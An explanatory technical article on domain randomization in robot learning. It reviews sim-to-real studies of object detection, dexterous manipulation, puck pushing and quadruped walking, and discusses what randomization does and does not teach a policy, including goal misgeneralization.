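# Domain randomization in robot learning: what it makes a policy invariant to, and whether it settles the goal

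## What domain randomization is and what it holds fixed

Domain randomization is a method for sim-to-real transfer, which means training a robot in computer simulation so that the learned skill also works on physical hardware. Engineers train the robot in a very large number of simulations, rather than in one built as faithfully as possible, and draw the properties of each at random, such as the colour of the table, the position of the lamps, the weight of an object, the friction of a fingertip, and the delay between a command and a motion. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) gave the idea its best-known wording, that with enough variety in the simulator, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". Robot hands, four-legged robots and racing drones have since learned this way, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics*,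 a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists the method among the most popular routes to sim-to-real transfer.

The idea predates deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos et al., 2021) traces it to 1995, when Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to a robot's sensors and motors during learning and achieved arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. Two years later, Jakobi argued that a simulation can be arbitrarily inaccurate or incomplete as long as the controllers trained in it succeed reliably. Recent methods go beyond adding noise and change the simulator's own parameters.

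### Why robots train in simulation

The example used throughout is a five-fingered robot hand that OpenAI trained to rotate a block on its palm to a target orientation with its fingers (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*). As soon as the hand succeeds, it gets a new target. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a neural network tries actions and receives scores, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely.

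Tobin and colleagues estimate that learning by trial and error takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect on a physical robot. They add that random exploration on physical hardware can be dangerous. OpenAI's computers produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. Its physical robot hand kept breaking even though the team used it only for testing, and each repair tended to change the hand a little, so measurements from different weeks come from slightly different robots. A program can also score every simulated attempt automatically, because the simulator holds the exact position of everything in the scene.

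The drawback is that the simulated hand differs from the real one. Roboticists call these differences the reality gap. The simulator leaves out some physical effects. Tendons move the fingers of the real hand, whereas OpenAI's model applied torque directly at the joints, and its contacts were rigid where real surfaces deform a little. Other effects are simulated with inaccurate values, because friction or damping is hard to measure and drifts as parts wear. Simple renderers omit lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion, and simulated sensor noise usually follows a plain bell curve, though real noise depends on temperature, motion and the surface in view. Aljalbout and colleagues add that real motors lag behind commands, battery voltage drops under load, and firmware that the manufacturer does not disclose filters the commands.

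These simulator errors do more harm to a learned policy than to a hand-written controller, because training searches for whatever scores well, and that can include behavior that exploits an error. Errors can also do harm without being exploited. Muratore and colleagues note that simulators tend to underestimate friction, so a policy trained in one may send commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

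Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from what they call the performance gap, the difference between a policy's average scores in simulation and on the robot. Domain randomization depends on this distinction. Nobody can close the reality gap completely, but the performance gap may still be small if the policy tolerates the remaining differences between simulation and reality.

### The training objective

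The state is the complete situation inside the simulator, including the block's position and speed and the angle of every joint. An observation is the part of the state that the robot's sensors would measure. OpenAI's network received the fingertip positions, the block's position and the rotation still needed to reach the target. The team left out the hand's built-in touch sensors because their readings would have been hard to simulate. A policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Here it was a neural network that chose small changes of joint angle about twelve times a second. The transition dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. An episode is one attempt from start to finish.

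The reward function is the rule that scores the policy's behavior. In the block task, the reward at each step was the decrease in the angle between the block and its target orientation, so turning the block away and back earned no net reward. Reaching a target added 5 points, and dropping the block subtracted 20.

Write λ for the full list of randomized quantities, the environment parameters: one number for friction, one for the block's mass, others for lights and camera positions. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, use this notation, with P for the distribution from which the computer draws λ. Training then looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

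J(π) = E<sub>λ∼P</sub> [ E<sub>episodes of π in λ</sub> [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. E stands for an average. The inner average is the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning in one environment, and domain randomization adds only the outer average over λ. In practice, the computer draws a new λ for each episode and updates the network on the pooled results. It usually keeps physical quantities constant within an episode. Muratore and colleagues explain why with the example of a stack of cubes. If the cubes changed size at every time step, they would lose contact or overlap, and the simulation would be full of motion that no real stack shows. They also note that drawing once per episode has no rigorous theoretical justification.

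Domain randomization maximizes average reward across simulations, so the resulting policy can be worse than an alternative in some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the simulated blocks are slippery and half are sticky. A firm grip earns 30 points on slippery blocks and 20 on sticky ones, an average of 25. A loose grip earns 5 and 40, an average of 22.5. A policy limited to one grip will use the firm one, though it is worse for the sticky blocks. A policy that first found out which block it had could average close to 35. That takes memory, so OpenAI used a memory policy, an LSTM network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The block's weight, for example, stays the same for a whole episode, so the first movements can reveal it. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that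 when the environment is drawn at random and hidden from the learner, the best policy usually depends on the history of the episode, not just the present state.

Some parts of this set-up change with λ and others do not:

| Part | In the block task | Changes with λ? |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | camera images, noise on measured positions, markers that freeze for a moment | yes |
| Transition dynamics | masses, friction, damping, motor strength, delays | yes |
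| Reward function | angle gained, 5 for a target, −20 for a drop | no |
| Policy | a single network for all environments | no, though its memory can lead it to act differently |

The mathematics allows the reward to vary across environments. Muratore and colleagues write it with a subscript for the environment, and Chen and colleagues, whose environments share one reward function and differ only in dynamics, note that their result extends easily to varying rewards. Engineers hold the reward fixed because, in practice, all the variation serves a single task. Muratore and colleagues describe domain randomization as a special form of meta-learning (learning across many related tasks) in which the robot's "task remains qualitatively unchanged but the environment varies".

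In the block task, the target orientation changes from one goal to the next, but the network observes the remaining rotation, and the rule that turns rotation into reward never changes. The reward exists only in the simulator. It depends on the exact state, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards often rely on information, such as exact collisions, that is unavailable on the physical system. OpenAI's network did not take the reward as an input even in training; the reward affected it only through updates to its weights. Those updates stop before the network runs on the robot, so the hand uses the weights learned in simulation.

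### Four things randomization might buy

When a policy trained this way works on a robot, there are several possible explanations, and the usual terms don't clearly distinguish them. Muratore and colleagues note, for example, that "robustness" is used in the literature for both quick recovery from a push and tolerance of errors in the model. Four explanations are worth distinguishing, and each has its own test.

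Perceptual invariance concerns what the robot sees. For example, a good estimate of a block's position should not change when a lamp is dimmed. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) credits this invariance for an early success, a drone that Sadeghi and Levine trained purely on synthetic images. According to the paper, randomized rendering made the network's internal representation insensitive to surface appearance, so it relied on geometry to find open space. The test for perceptual invariance is to change the look of the scene but not the physics, and check whether the estimate or the action stays the same.

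From here on, "robustness" means only that the physics of a task allows one fixed way of acting to succeed under different conditions. For example, a firm grip with all five fingers may hold both a light block and a heavy one, so the hand doesn't need to find out which it is holding. We can test for robustness by changing the masses or the friction and checking whether the same way of acting still succeeds.

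Adaptation reaches the same outcome by different means. The hand handles the block for a few seconds, in effect estimates how slippery it is, and then grips accordingly. Changing actions in response to observations is not enough to count as adaptation, because any policy does that. A thermostat, for example, reacts to temperature without learning anything about the house. The test is to run the policy in two environments with different physics and check whether, in the same momentary situation, its earlier observations in the episode make it act differently and suitably for each environment.

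The last possibility is that the learner has picked up the intended goal. Suppose a careless version of the block task always used targets with the same face of the block on top. A policy could then earn the same reward by matching the target, as the engineers intended, or by getting that face on top and lining up the sides. The second is a proxy goal, one that earns the same reward in training but calls for different behaviour somewhere else. Randomizing friction, mass, lighting and delay would not separate the two goals, however wide the ranges, because both call for the same behaviour in every one of those environments. A single target with another face on top would separate them. (OpenAI's targets did put different faces on top, so its hand did not have this problem.) The test is to place the policy in a distinguishing environment, where the intended goal and the proxy call for different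 behaviour, and see which it pursues.

A policy could pass the tests for invariance, robustness and adaptation but fail this one. It would then skillfully turn blocks to the wrong face, even when they were heavy, slippery or badly lit. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in a new environment but pursues a proxy for the intended goal. Ordinary sim-to-real experiments seldom test for it because the physical trial normally repeats the training task, so pursuing a proxy that earned full reward in simulation earns it again on the robot.

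### Alternatives to randomization

The oldest alternative is system identification, which means measuring the real system and setting the simulator's parameters to match. Tobin and colleagues call it time-consuming and error-prone, and it cannot help with effects that the simulator lacks. Careful identification can still be enough by itself. Díez and Aznar report that Azzam and colleagues identified a drone's dynamics so carefully that a navigation policy succeeded in 90% of real-world trials without any randomization. Most teams combine identification with randomization. OpenAI, for example, calibrated its simulated hand and then centred many of the randomization ranges on the calibrated values.

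Other approaches use real-world data during training. Domain adaptation aligns simulated and real data, for instance by training a network to represent both kinds of image in the same way. Díez and Aznar did this for a cheap indoor robot with 45,225 randomized simulated images and 4,556 real ones. Their network classified about 91% of real images correctly, well above networks trained on either source alone. Engineers can also fine-tune, or continue training on the robot itself, which Tobin and colleagues say is often faster than training there from scratch. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning needs a reward that someone can measure outside the simulator. Engineers can also keep the randomization and use robot data to correct its ranges. Muratore and colleagues judge that policies trained this way usually perform better on the robot than policies trained on fixed ranges. Fixed randomization,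 however, allows transfer with no real training data, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer.

### How the founding hypothesis can fail

Tobin and colleagues tested the hypothesis behind zero-shot transfer, that a model trained in varied enough simulations will work in the real world without further training. Chen and colleagues make this an explicit assumption by treating the simulator as a set of environments that includes the real world, though the learner does not know which member is the real one. With further conditions, they prove limits on how much worse the policy can do in reality than the best possible policy. The assumption can be false in two ways.

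The real robot's physical parameters may fall outside the randomized range. OpenAI scaled friction by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, so a fingertip worn down to half of its calibrated friction would be outside the network's training range. This matters because learning methods are better at interpolating between cases they have seen than at extrapolating beyond them, according to *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019). Wider ranges would cover more cases, but they can require much more training. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with all of it. Muratore and colleagues also warn that with too much noise, the policy learns nothing. Akkaya and colleagues later had an algorithm widen the ranges step by step as the policy improved.

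A policy can still fail on a robot whose parameters all lie inside their ranges, because the training data may include almost no similar robots. Most methods draw each parameter independently, so with twenty parameters, the chance that a single draw puts all of them in the upper half of their ranges is about one in a million.

Reality may also differ from the simulator in ways that no parameter describes. The edge of OpenAI's block sometimes caught in a screw hole of the real hand. The simulated hand had no screw holes, so no choice of randomization ranges could have produced one. When the team replaced the block with a ball, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They guessed that either they had not randomized any of the simulator's settings for rolling, or a rolling object is much more sensitive to imperfections like the screw holes. The first would be an omission from λ that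 they could quickly fix, and the second would be a gap in the simulator. Engineers try to compensate for such gaps with substitutes, as OpenAI did by applying small random forces to the simulated block. Random forces reproduce some of the effects of a missing mechanism, but they don't hold an edge in place as a hole does.

The real environment probably doesn't have to fall strictly within the simulated set, at least in appearance. Tobin and colleagues coloured their simulated scenes only with flat colours, gradients and checker patterns, which no real laboratory looks like, and the network still located objects in ordinary webcam pictures. There is less evidence that this holds for physics. Muratore and colleagues knew of no research, as of 2021, suggesting that physically impossible dynamics, such as bodies with negative mass, are useful for training.

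## Finding blocks on a table with random textures

Tobin and colleagues chose a narrow task to test their hypothesis. A neural network had to return the coordinates of a particular object on a table from one webcam picture. Ordinary motion-planning software could then move a robot's gripper to those coordinates. The system learned only vision, so the experiment tested only one part of the reality gap, the difference between rendered and real pictures.

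### The training pictures

The team trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric shapes, including a cube, a cone, a cylinder and a tetrahedron. Each detector was a convolutional neural network, the usual design for images at the time. Each training example paired a rendered picture with the object's exact position, taken from the simulator. Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Networks often got stuck predicting the centre of the table for every picture, which the team avoided by making the adjustments about ten times smaller than usual.

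The pictures came from the built-in renderer of MuJoCo, a physics simulator, which does not aim at realism. For each picture the program drew the following at random:

- the surface of every object, the table, the floor, the robot and the background, as a flat colour, a gradient between two colours or a two-colour checker pattern
- the number of lights, with their positions, directions and highlights
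- the camera's position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm around a rough estimate of where the real camera stood, its direction (up to 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, off its aim) and its field of view (up to 5% wider or narrower)
- between 0 and 10 distractors, which are other objects that the network has to ignore
- the positions of all the objects, and some noise on the image

The table's height stayed fixed. A single camera cannot easily distinguish a small object nearby from a large one farther away, and a known table height removes most of that ambiguity. Each detector's target also kept the same size and shape.

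### How accurate the detectors were

For the test, the team took 480 webcam photographs of real objects on a real table, 60 for each shape. The object lay alone in 20 of the 60, had distractors around it in another 20, and had distractors around it and was partly hidden by another object in the last 20. The team did not control the lighting, and left tape, wires and part of the robot in view.

The main reported result is an average error of about 1.5 cm. Averaging the published figures over the eight shapes gives about 1.0 cm for an object alone, 1.2 cm with distractors and 1.6 cm with partial occlusion. The hexagonal prism was easiest, with errors of 0.6 to 1.0 cm. The partly hidden tetrahedron was hardest, at 3.2 cm with a spread of 5.8 cm, so a few very large errors probably account for much of its average. The team tried six training settings for each experiment and reported the best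 network. If they chose it by its error on the same photographs used for these figures, its error on new photographs would probably be somewhat larger.

The error was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures, so the detectors lost accuracy on real ones. Tobin and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the simulator. During training they used the usual protection against overfitting, checking the network on held-back data, but that data was also simulated. Such a check can't detect that a network depends on a quirk of the renderer, because the held-back pictures contain the same quirk. Only real pictures could reveal it, and zero-shot transfer rules out using them in training. Even so, the detectors were about as accurate as a traditional single-camera method that used higher-resolution images.

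The detectors were also accurate enough for grasping. The team put two of their most consistent detectors on a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with one arm) and had it pick the target out of 20 increasingly cluttered scenes per detector. It succeeded in 38 of 40 trials, some with distractors in orientations that training had not included. They then trained a detector for a can of Spam, using geometric shapes as distractors, and the robot picked the can out from among other groceries in 9 of 10 trials.

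### Which randomizations mattered

Tobin and colleagues then left out parts of the method one at a time and trained each version on 20,000 pictures. The table gives the average error on real photographs, in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Without image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Without camera randomization | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
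| Without distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Noise made almost no difference to the final error, and camera randomization gave a modest, consistent gain. Textures mattered more. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell sharply when the team used fewer than 1,000 combinations of textures and lighting. With 1,000 combinations, 10,000 pictures did about as well as 1,000 pictures, so when data are scarce, new textures help more than new object positions.

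The network did not need to start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs, although the team had expected that it would. Pretraining helped when there were few training pictures, and a pretrained network was fairly accurate with as few as 5,000. With enough rendered pictures, a network starting from random weights did nearly as well, and it gave the best result in 13 of the 24 combinations of shape and test condition.

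Without distractors in training, every image showed a cube alone on a table, so the detector could have scored perfectly by locating either the cube or whatever was on the table. Adding a cylinder to the scene separates these two rules, because the correct label is still the cube's position. The jump in error from 1.5 cm to more than 7 cm would be expected if the network had learned something closer to the second rule, though the error alone can't prove that. A scene with a distractor is therefore a distinguishing environment in the sense introduced earlier, although the detector only locates a target and doesn't pursue a goal.

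### Color, and the red block

The program chose each object's colour without regard to its position or to which object was the target, so colour carried no information about the label. A network that relied on colour would have done worse in training than one that ignored it. Shape and size did carry information, because only they always distinguished the target from its surroundings. Tobin and colleagues report that the detectors could pick out the target even when it lay close to other objects of the same colour. It is unclear whether shape or size mattered more, since every cube in training had the same size.

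Randomizing a property independently of the label amounts to declaring it irrelevant to the task. Sometimes that declaration is false. Suppose the task is to find the red block, and two cubes of equal size lie 20 cm apart, one red and one blue. An engineer who follows the recipe literally will give both cubes random colours before rendering the picture. The label still holds the position of the block that was originally red, but the picture no longer shows which one that is. A network trained on squared error does best by answering with the average of the positions that are possible given the picture x:

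best answer(x) = E[ position | x ] = ½ p₁ + ½ p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the positions of the two cubes. The best answer is the point on the bare table halfway between them, 10 cm from each. More pictures or wider variation in colour would not change this answer, because the randomization has removed the only information that could show which cube is the target.

The engineer could fix this without reducing the variety. For example, each picture could show one cube among other shapes, all in random colours, with exactly one red object. If the labels give the position of the cube, the network has to learn shape and ignore colour. If they give the position of the red object, it has to do the reverse. The pictures and the randomization are the same in both cases, so the labels determine what the network learns to find. Randomization breaks accidental links between shape and colour. If the cube were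 always the red object, either set of labels would teach the network an unknown mixture of "cube" and "red".

In practice, engineers tend not to randomize such a property. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GS-Playground*, trained a four-legged robot to walk to a red traffic cone using its camera. They randomized the cone's position, the camera's pose, image noise, motion blur and some of the physics, but they do not list the cone's colour.

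*RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to the red-block example. A robot arm had to pick the green marker out of three and put it in a bowl. A policy that used depth images, which record distance but no colour, succeeded in 30% of trials, about what choosing a marker at random would give. A policy trained on realistic colour video succeeded in 70%. With about ten trials per condition, the match with chance is only suggestive. A third policy, trained with random textures on the objects, never succeeded. A policy trained on the plain, unrandomized renderings also never succeeded, so the failure may have a cause other than the textures hiding which marker was green.

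### Drones before, cars after

Sadeghi and Levine (2016) randomized images this way before Tobin and colleagues did. In *CAD2RL*, they trained the drone mentioned earlier in simulation, then flew it through real corridors. They built twelve simulated corridors by hand, trained in nine of them, and varied the wall textures, lights and furniture. The network divided each camera image into a 41 × 41 grid and estimated, for each square, how well the drone would avoid obstacles if it flew that way.

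In one university building the drone covered 164 m with 6 collisions. A simpler network, which predicted only whether the next metre was free, had 13 collisions over nearly the same distance. In a second building, with narrower corridors and glossy walls, the drone had 4 collisions over about 54 m and the simpler network had 7. On another flight the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind it. The training corridors had no reflective doors, just as OpenAI's simulated hand had no screw holes.

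Tobin and colleagues distinguish their work from Sadeghi and Levine's drone study in three ways. The drone had to avoid walls, which doesn't need centimetre precision. Sadeghi and Levine chose from about 200 prepared materials, most of them realistic, while Tobin's program generated hundreds of thousands of unrealistic ones. The drone's network also started from ImageNet weights, so the paper's subtitle, which describes flight "without a Single Real Image", is accurate only for the training after that.

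Sadeghi and Levine also compared variety with realism. They tested networks on marking the free space in 620 real corridor images, using a depth camera for the correct answers. A network trained on the randomized corridors clearly beat one trained on a realistic 3D reconstruction of a corridor, even though the reconstruction came from one of the buildings in the test. They concluded that realistic rendering should not automatically be preferred to less realistic but more diverse rendering. However, the reconstruction covered only one building, against nine randomized corridors, so the comparison doesn't show how realistic rendering with equal variety would have performed.

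Other researchers soon used the method for more than locating objects. In *Transferring End-to-End Visuomotor Control from Simulation to Real World* (2017), a single network turned camera images and joint angles directly into motor velocities, and a real arm used this network to pick up a cube and drop it in a basket. OpenAI's block-turning robot hand also relied on vision networks trained on randomized renderings.

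*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018) moved from plain blocks to cars in street photographs. The team's program placed up to 14 cars, drawn from 36 models, in front of a random photograph, covered them with textures from 8,000 other photographs, and added floating shapes as distractors. The team compared 100,000 of these pictures, as training data, with Virtual KITTI, a set of about 2,500 rendered street scenes designed to reproduce the real driving images in KITTI. They tested on 500 real KITTI images and measured average precision, a score up to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the cars and falls as it raises more false alarms.

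Training on the random pictures gave higher scores with two of three detector designs, 71.5 against 64.6 and 46.3 against 36.1, and a slightly lower score with the strongest, 78.1 against 79.7. Tremblay and colleagues stopped training when the score on the test images levelled off, which makes all of these numbers somewhat optimistic. They also think the detectors missed some cars because the training pictures placed cars at random, while real parked cars stand in rows.

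A separate run with everything randomized scored 73.7. Fixing the lights lowered the score to 67.6, and leaving the cars untextured lowered it to 69.0. Removing the distractors lowered it by only 1.1 points, a much smaller loss than Tobin and colleagues saw, probably because the photographs behind the cars served part of the same purpose as the distractors.

Real images made a larger difference than any of this. Tremblay and colleagues reached 98.5 by further training the strongest detector on 6,000 real KITTI images, some 20 points more than with synthetic training alone. Training on the real images alone gave a score about 2% lower, so synthetic training was a useful addition to real data but far from a replacement for it. The kind of real image also mattered. A detector trained only on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that includes cars, scored 56.1 on KITTI, and further training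 on the random renderings raised its score to 83.7.

### Random textures beside photorealistic rendering

Random textures originally appealed to researchers largely because the images took little computing power to render. Graphics hardware can now produce realistic images in bulk, and opinion has shifted. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025), a paper on benchmarks, argues that policies trained on low-quality images lose a good deal of performance on real robots, while high-quality images can allow transfer with no further training.

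In one of the more careful comparisons, *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid robot learned to open doors from camera images, and the team varied only how the training doors looked. When the training doors were plain grey, the robot opened 5 to 20% of unseen doors, depending on the type of door. With random flat colours and random lighting, which the team identifies with the method of Tobin and others, it opened 66 to 70%. With random realistic materials and the same lighting, it opened 81 to 86%. Keeping those materials but removing the lighting variation lowered success by 8 to 25 percentage points.

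By these numbers, the old recipe still provides most of the gain. The team seems to have run this comparison in simulation, with held-out textures from the same kind of renderer, which would favour the realistic materials. They tested the full version on real doors, where it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert humans controlling the same robot remotely.

Huang and colleagues used a generative video model to make simulated recordings look realistic while keeping the simulated motion. Over eight tasks on real robots, policies trained on these videos succeeded 71% of the time, against 20% for random textures and lighting and 10% for raw renderings. But the real tests had clutter, and for the main pick-and-place tasks, the generated videos included extra objects on the table while the random-texture training did not. When the team cleared the table, success rates on those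 tasks were 80% for generated videos, 70% for random textures and lighting, and 48% for raw renderings. Most of the generated videos' advantage on those tasks came from the extra objects, whose importance Tobin and colleagues had measured nine years earlier.

On the fridge and drawer tasks, the random-texture policy failed every time, while the video-trained one succeeded in 70% and 90% of trials. Clutter doesn't explain this gap. Huang and colleagues point out that a handle often has the same texture as the door around it, so the robot has to rely on fine visual detail. They call the transfer zero-shot, but the video model that supplied the realism had learned from about 130,000 clips of real robots.

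Jia and colleagues trained a robot arm to lift a cube using a simulated copy of the actual scene. They made the copy by Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a place from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs. The arm succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials, while the same training in each of three conventional simulators gave 0 of 20. All four versions randomized the camera's pose and the image's brightness, contrast and exposure, but the team lists no random textures for any of them. The result is strong evidence against crude rendering with mild variation, but it doesn't show how well Tobin's method would have done.

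Most recent projects combine the two approaches by randomizing within realistic images. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, gives each object a list of plausible finishes, such as ceramic or brushed metal, and varies the colour and strength of the lights. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats realistic rendering as another factor to vary, along with lighting, backgrounds and distractors. In *VLK* (2026), where a humanoid robot learns in reconstructed real scenes, varying the light and the camera raised success at walking from 41% to 90%, and varying the light alone raised it to 87%. The test took place in simulation, with the same kinds of disturbance as training.

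Variety is still needed even when the videos are realistic. Huang and colleagues halved their set of simulated recordings and generated several videos with different furnishings from each one. On the fridge and drawer tasks, the success rate was 0% with one video per recording and 65% with two.

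## Randomized physics on a robot arm and on a four-legged robot

Unlike random textures, which change only how a scene looks, dynamics randomization changes what happens when the robot acts. The same push sends a puck farther on a slippery table, and the same command may take effect after a shorter or longer delay. Two early studies reached opposite conclusions about the method. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, found that a robot arm failed every trial when trained without randomized physics. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, got a four-legged robot to walk without randomized physics and found designs that failed even with it.

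### Pushing a puck

Peng's robot, a Fetch arm with seven joints, had to push a puck across a table to a target. A trial succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target. The real puck weighed about 0.2 kg and had a radius of 6.5 cm. A motion-capture system tracked it, so the policy needed no camera images. The policy received the target and 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck. About 25 times a second, it output a small change in each joint's angle, which a conventional position controller carried out.

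The reward was 0 at each step with the puck on target and −1 at every other step. A learner that starts by moving at random almost never gets a 0, so it has little information about how to improve. The team solved this with hindsight experience replay. If the puck stopped in the wrong place, the training program could treat that place as the target, recompute the rewards and train on the attempt as a success.

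The program also drew a new target for every episode, so a policy could not succeed by always pushing the puck to the same spot. As with the block's top face, randomizing the physics alone would not have ruled out that strategy.

For the physics, the simulator drew 95 quantities, covering the following:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
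| Controller gains | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 |
| Puck damping | 0.01 to 0.2 Ns/m |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Average extra delay between actions | 1 to 8 ms |

The highest friction in these ranges is 50 times the lowest, and the highest joint damping is 100 times the lowest. The mechanical quantities stayed constant within an episode, while the exact delay and the observation noise changed at every step. The noise had a standard deviation equal to 5% of each measurement's usual spread.

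The policy had memory, like that of OpenAI's robot hand. One branch of the network was an LSTM that received the current state and the previous action at each step, from which it could infer the physics. The target carries no information about the physics, so it went only to a branch without memory. A separate network, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow from each action, and the training algorithm used these estimates to improve the policy. The critic received the true values of the randomized quantities, which does not prevent zero-shot transfer because the robot runs only the policy. Each policy trained on about 100 million steps, equivalent to some 46 days of pushing, which took about 8 hours to simulate on 100 processor cores.

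Peng and colleagues compared this policy with three others that had no LSTM.

| Policy | Success in randomized simulations | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM memory, randomized physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last 8 states and actions as extra input, randomized physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomized physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

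Neither policy in the last two rows had memory, so comparing them isolates the effect of randomization, and the difference between 67% and 0% is large even for so few trials. The evidence that memory helps is weaker, because the LSTM succeeded in about 25 of 28 trials and the randomized policy without memory in 8 of 12, a difference that could easily be chance.

The policy trained on fixed physics succeeded in half of the randomized simulations, so the real arm was harder for it than many of them. The team had done little calibration, and when they sent the same target motion to the real and simulated arms, the joints moved quite differently.

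Peng and colleagues describe the LSTM policy as adapting to the physics. In one test, they attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction and changed how it touched the table. The policy succeeded in 91% of trials, about as often as without the packet. This result is compatible with adaptation in the sense defined earlier, but also with robustness, since a policy that tracks the puck and corrects each error may not need an estimate of the friction. The team did not report a test that would distinguish the two. Memory can also help without any adaptation to the physics, by averaging out measurement noise.

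The team also trained LSTM policies with one kind of variation removed at a time. On the real arm, success fell from 89% to 64% with the arm's masses fixed, 48% with the puck's friction fixed, 29% with the timing between actions fixed, and 25% without observation noise. Each figure comes from 12 to 27 trials, so it is uncertain whether friction mattered more than mass, or noise more than timing. Still, the two largest drops came from removing variation in timing and sensor noise, which are easy to overlook in a task that seems to be about friction.

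### A four-legged robot that transferred without randomization

Xie and colleagues trained the Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, to walk, trot (diagonal legs move together) and pace (legs on the same side move together). The reward increased as the robot stayed closer to a crude reference motion. The policy, a small network without memory, output corrections to the joint angles of that reference. Every simulation used the same physics, and training took 6 to 8 hours on one graphics card.

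The policies worked on the physical robot immediately. Xie and colleagues then measured the largest disturbance each policy could take without the robot falling within 10 seconds.

| Largest tolerated disturbance | Trot, simulation | Trot, robot | Pace, simulation | Pace, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Motor gain reduced from 40 to | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
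| Added delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The simulation figures are averages over three policies. The team tested only one policy per gait on the robot, because falls could damage the hardware. The test is also lenient, since a robot that carried the bricks but ignored the commanded speed would pass.

The likely modelling errors were much smaller than these tolerances. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value. The control delay was under 4 ms, so a policy that tolerates 17 ms does not need training on random delays to handle it.

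### Two designs that failed either way

This result was surprising because policies that Peng and others had trained to perform similar gaits for the same model of robot needed further adaptation on the physical robot. Xie and colleagues suspected that two design choices explained the difference, and they tested each one.

The first was how stiffly the motors follow the policy. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple feedback rule running 500 times a second turns it into a torque:

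torque = k<sub>p</sub> × (target angle − actual angle) − k<sub>d</sub> × joint speed

The gain k<sub>p</sub> sets the stiffness. Xie and colleagues used 40 Nm per radian, while the earlier project had used 220. If a joint is 0.1 radians short of its target, a gain of 40 produces a torque of 4 Nm, and a gain of 160 produces 16 Nm. At a gain of 40, the real joints lagged well behind their targets even in undisturbed walking, so the target angle mainly set a force. A leg controlled by force gives way when it meets the ground earlier or later than planned. At a gain of 160, the joints followed their targets closely and the motion depended on the exact timing of each footfall. Sometimes the policy began the stroke meant for a foot on the ground before the foot had landed, and the leg kicked backwards. The team did not try 220 because higher gains can make the robot unstable.

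The other choice was whether to give the policy the body's velocity. The robot has no sensor for it, so the team estimated it from readings of the motion sensor, the joints and the feet. Without this input, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over.

Xie and colleagues trained both weakened designs, the stiff trot and the pace without velocity, with and without randomized physics. The randomization varied mass by 20%, inertia by 50% and the gain by 20 Nm per radian in either direction, and it varied the delay from 0 to 20 ms. All four combinations failed on the robot. Adding sideways pushes when training the pacing policy did not help either.

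Randomization could not make up for the missing velocity because no setting of λ supplies it. A policy with memory might have inferred the velocity from recent observations, but Xie's policy had no memory. Engineers now often give the policy an estimate of the velocity. In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the speed of a newer four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, whose motion sensor cannot measure it directly either.

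In simulation, randomization made the weakened designs better at tolerating delay and often worse at everything else. For the pacing policy without velocity input, it raised the tolerated delay from 12 to 38 ms but lowered the sideways push the policy could withstand from 22 to 13 N. It also lowered the mass the policy could carry from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomized quantities. The real delay was below 4 ms, so this robot did not need the extra tolerance.

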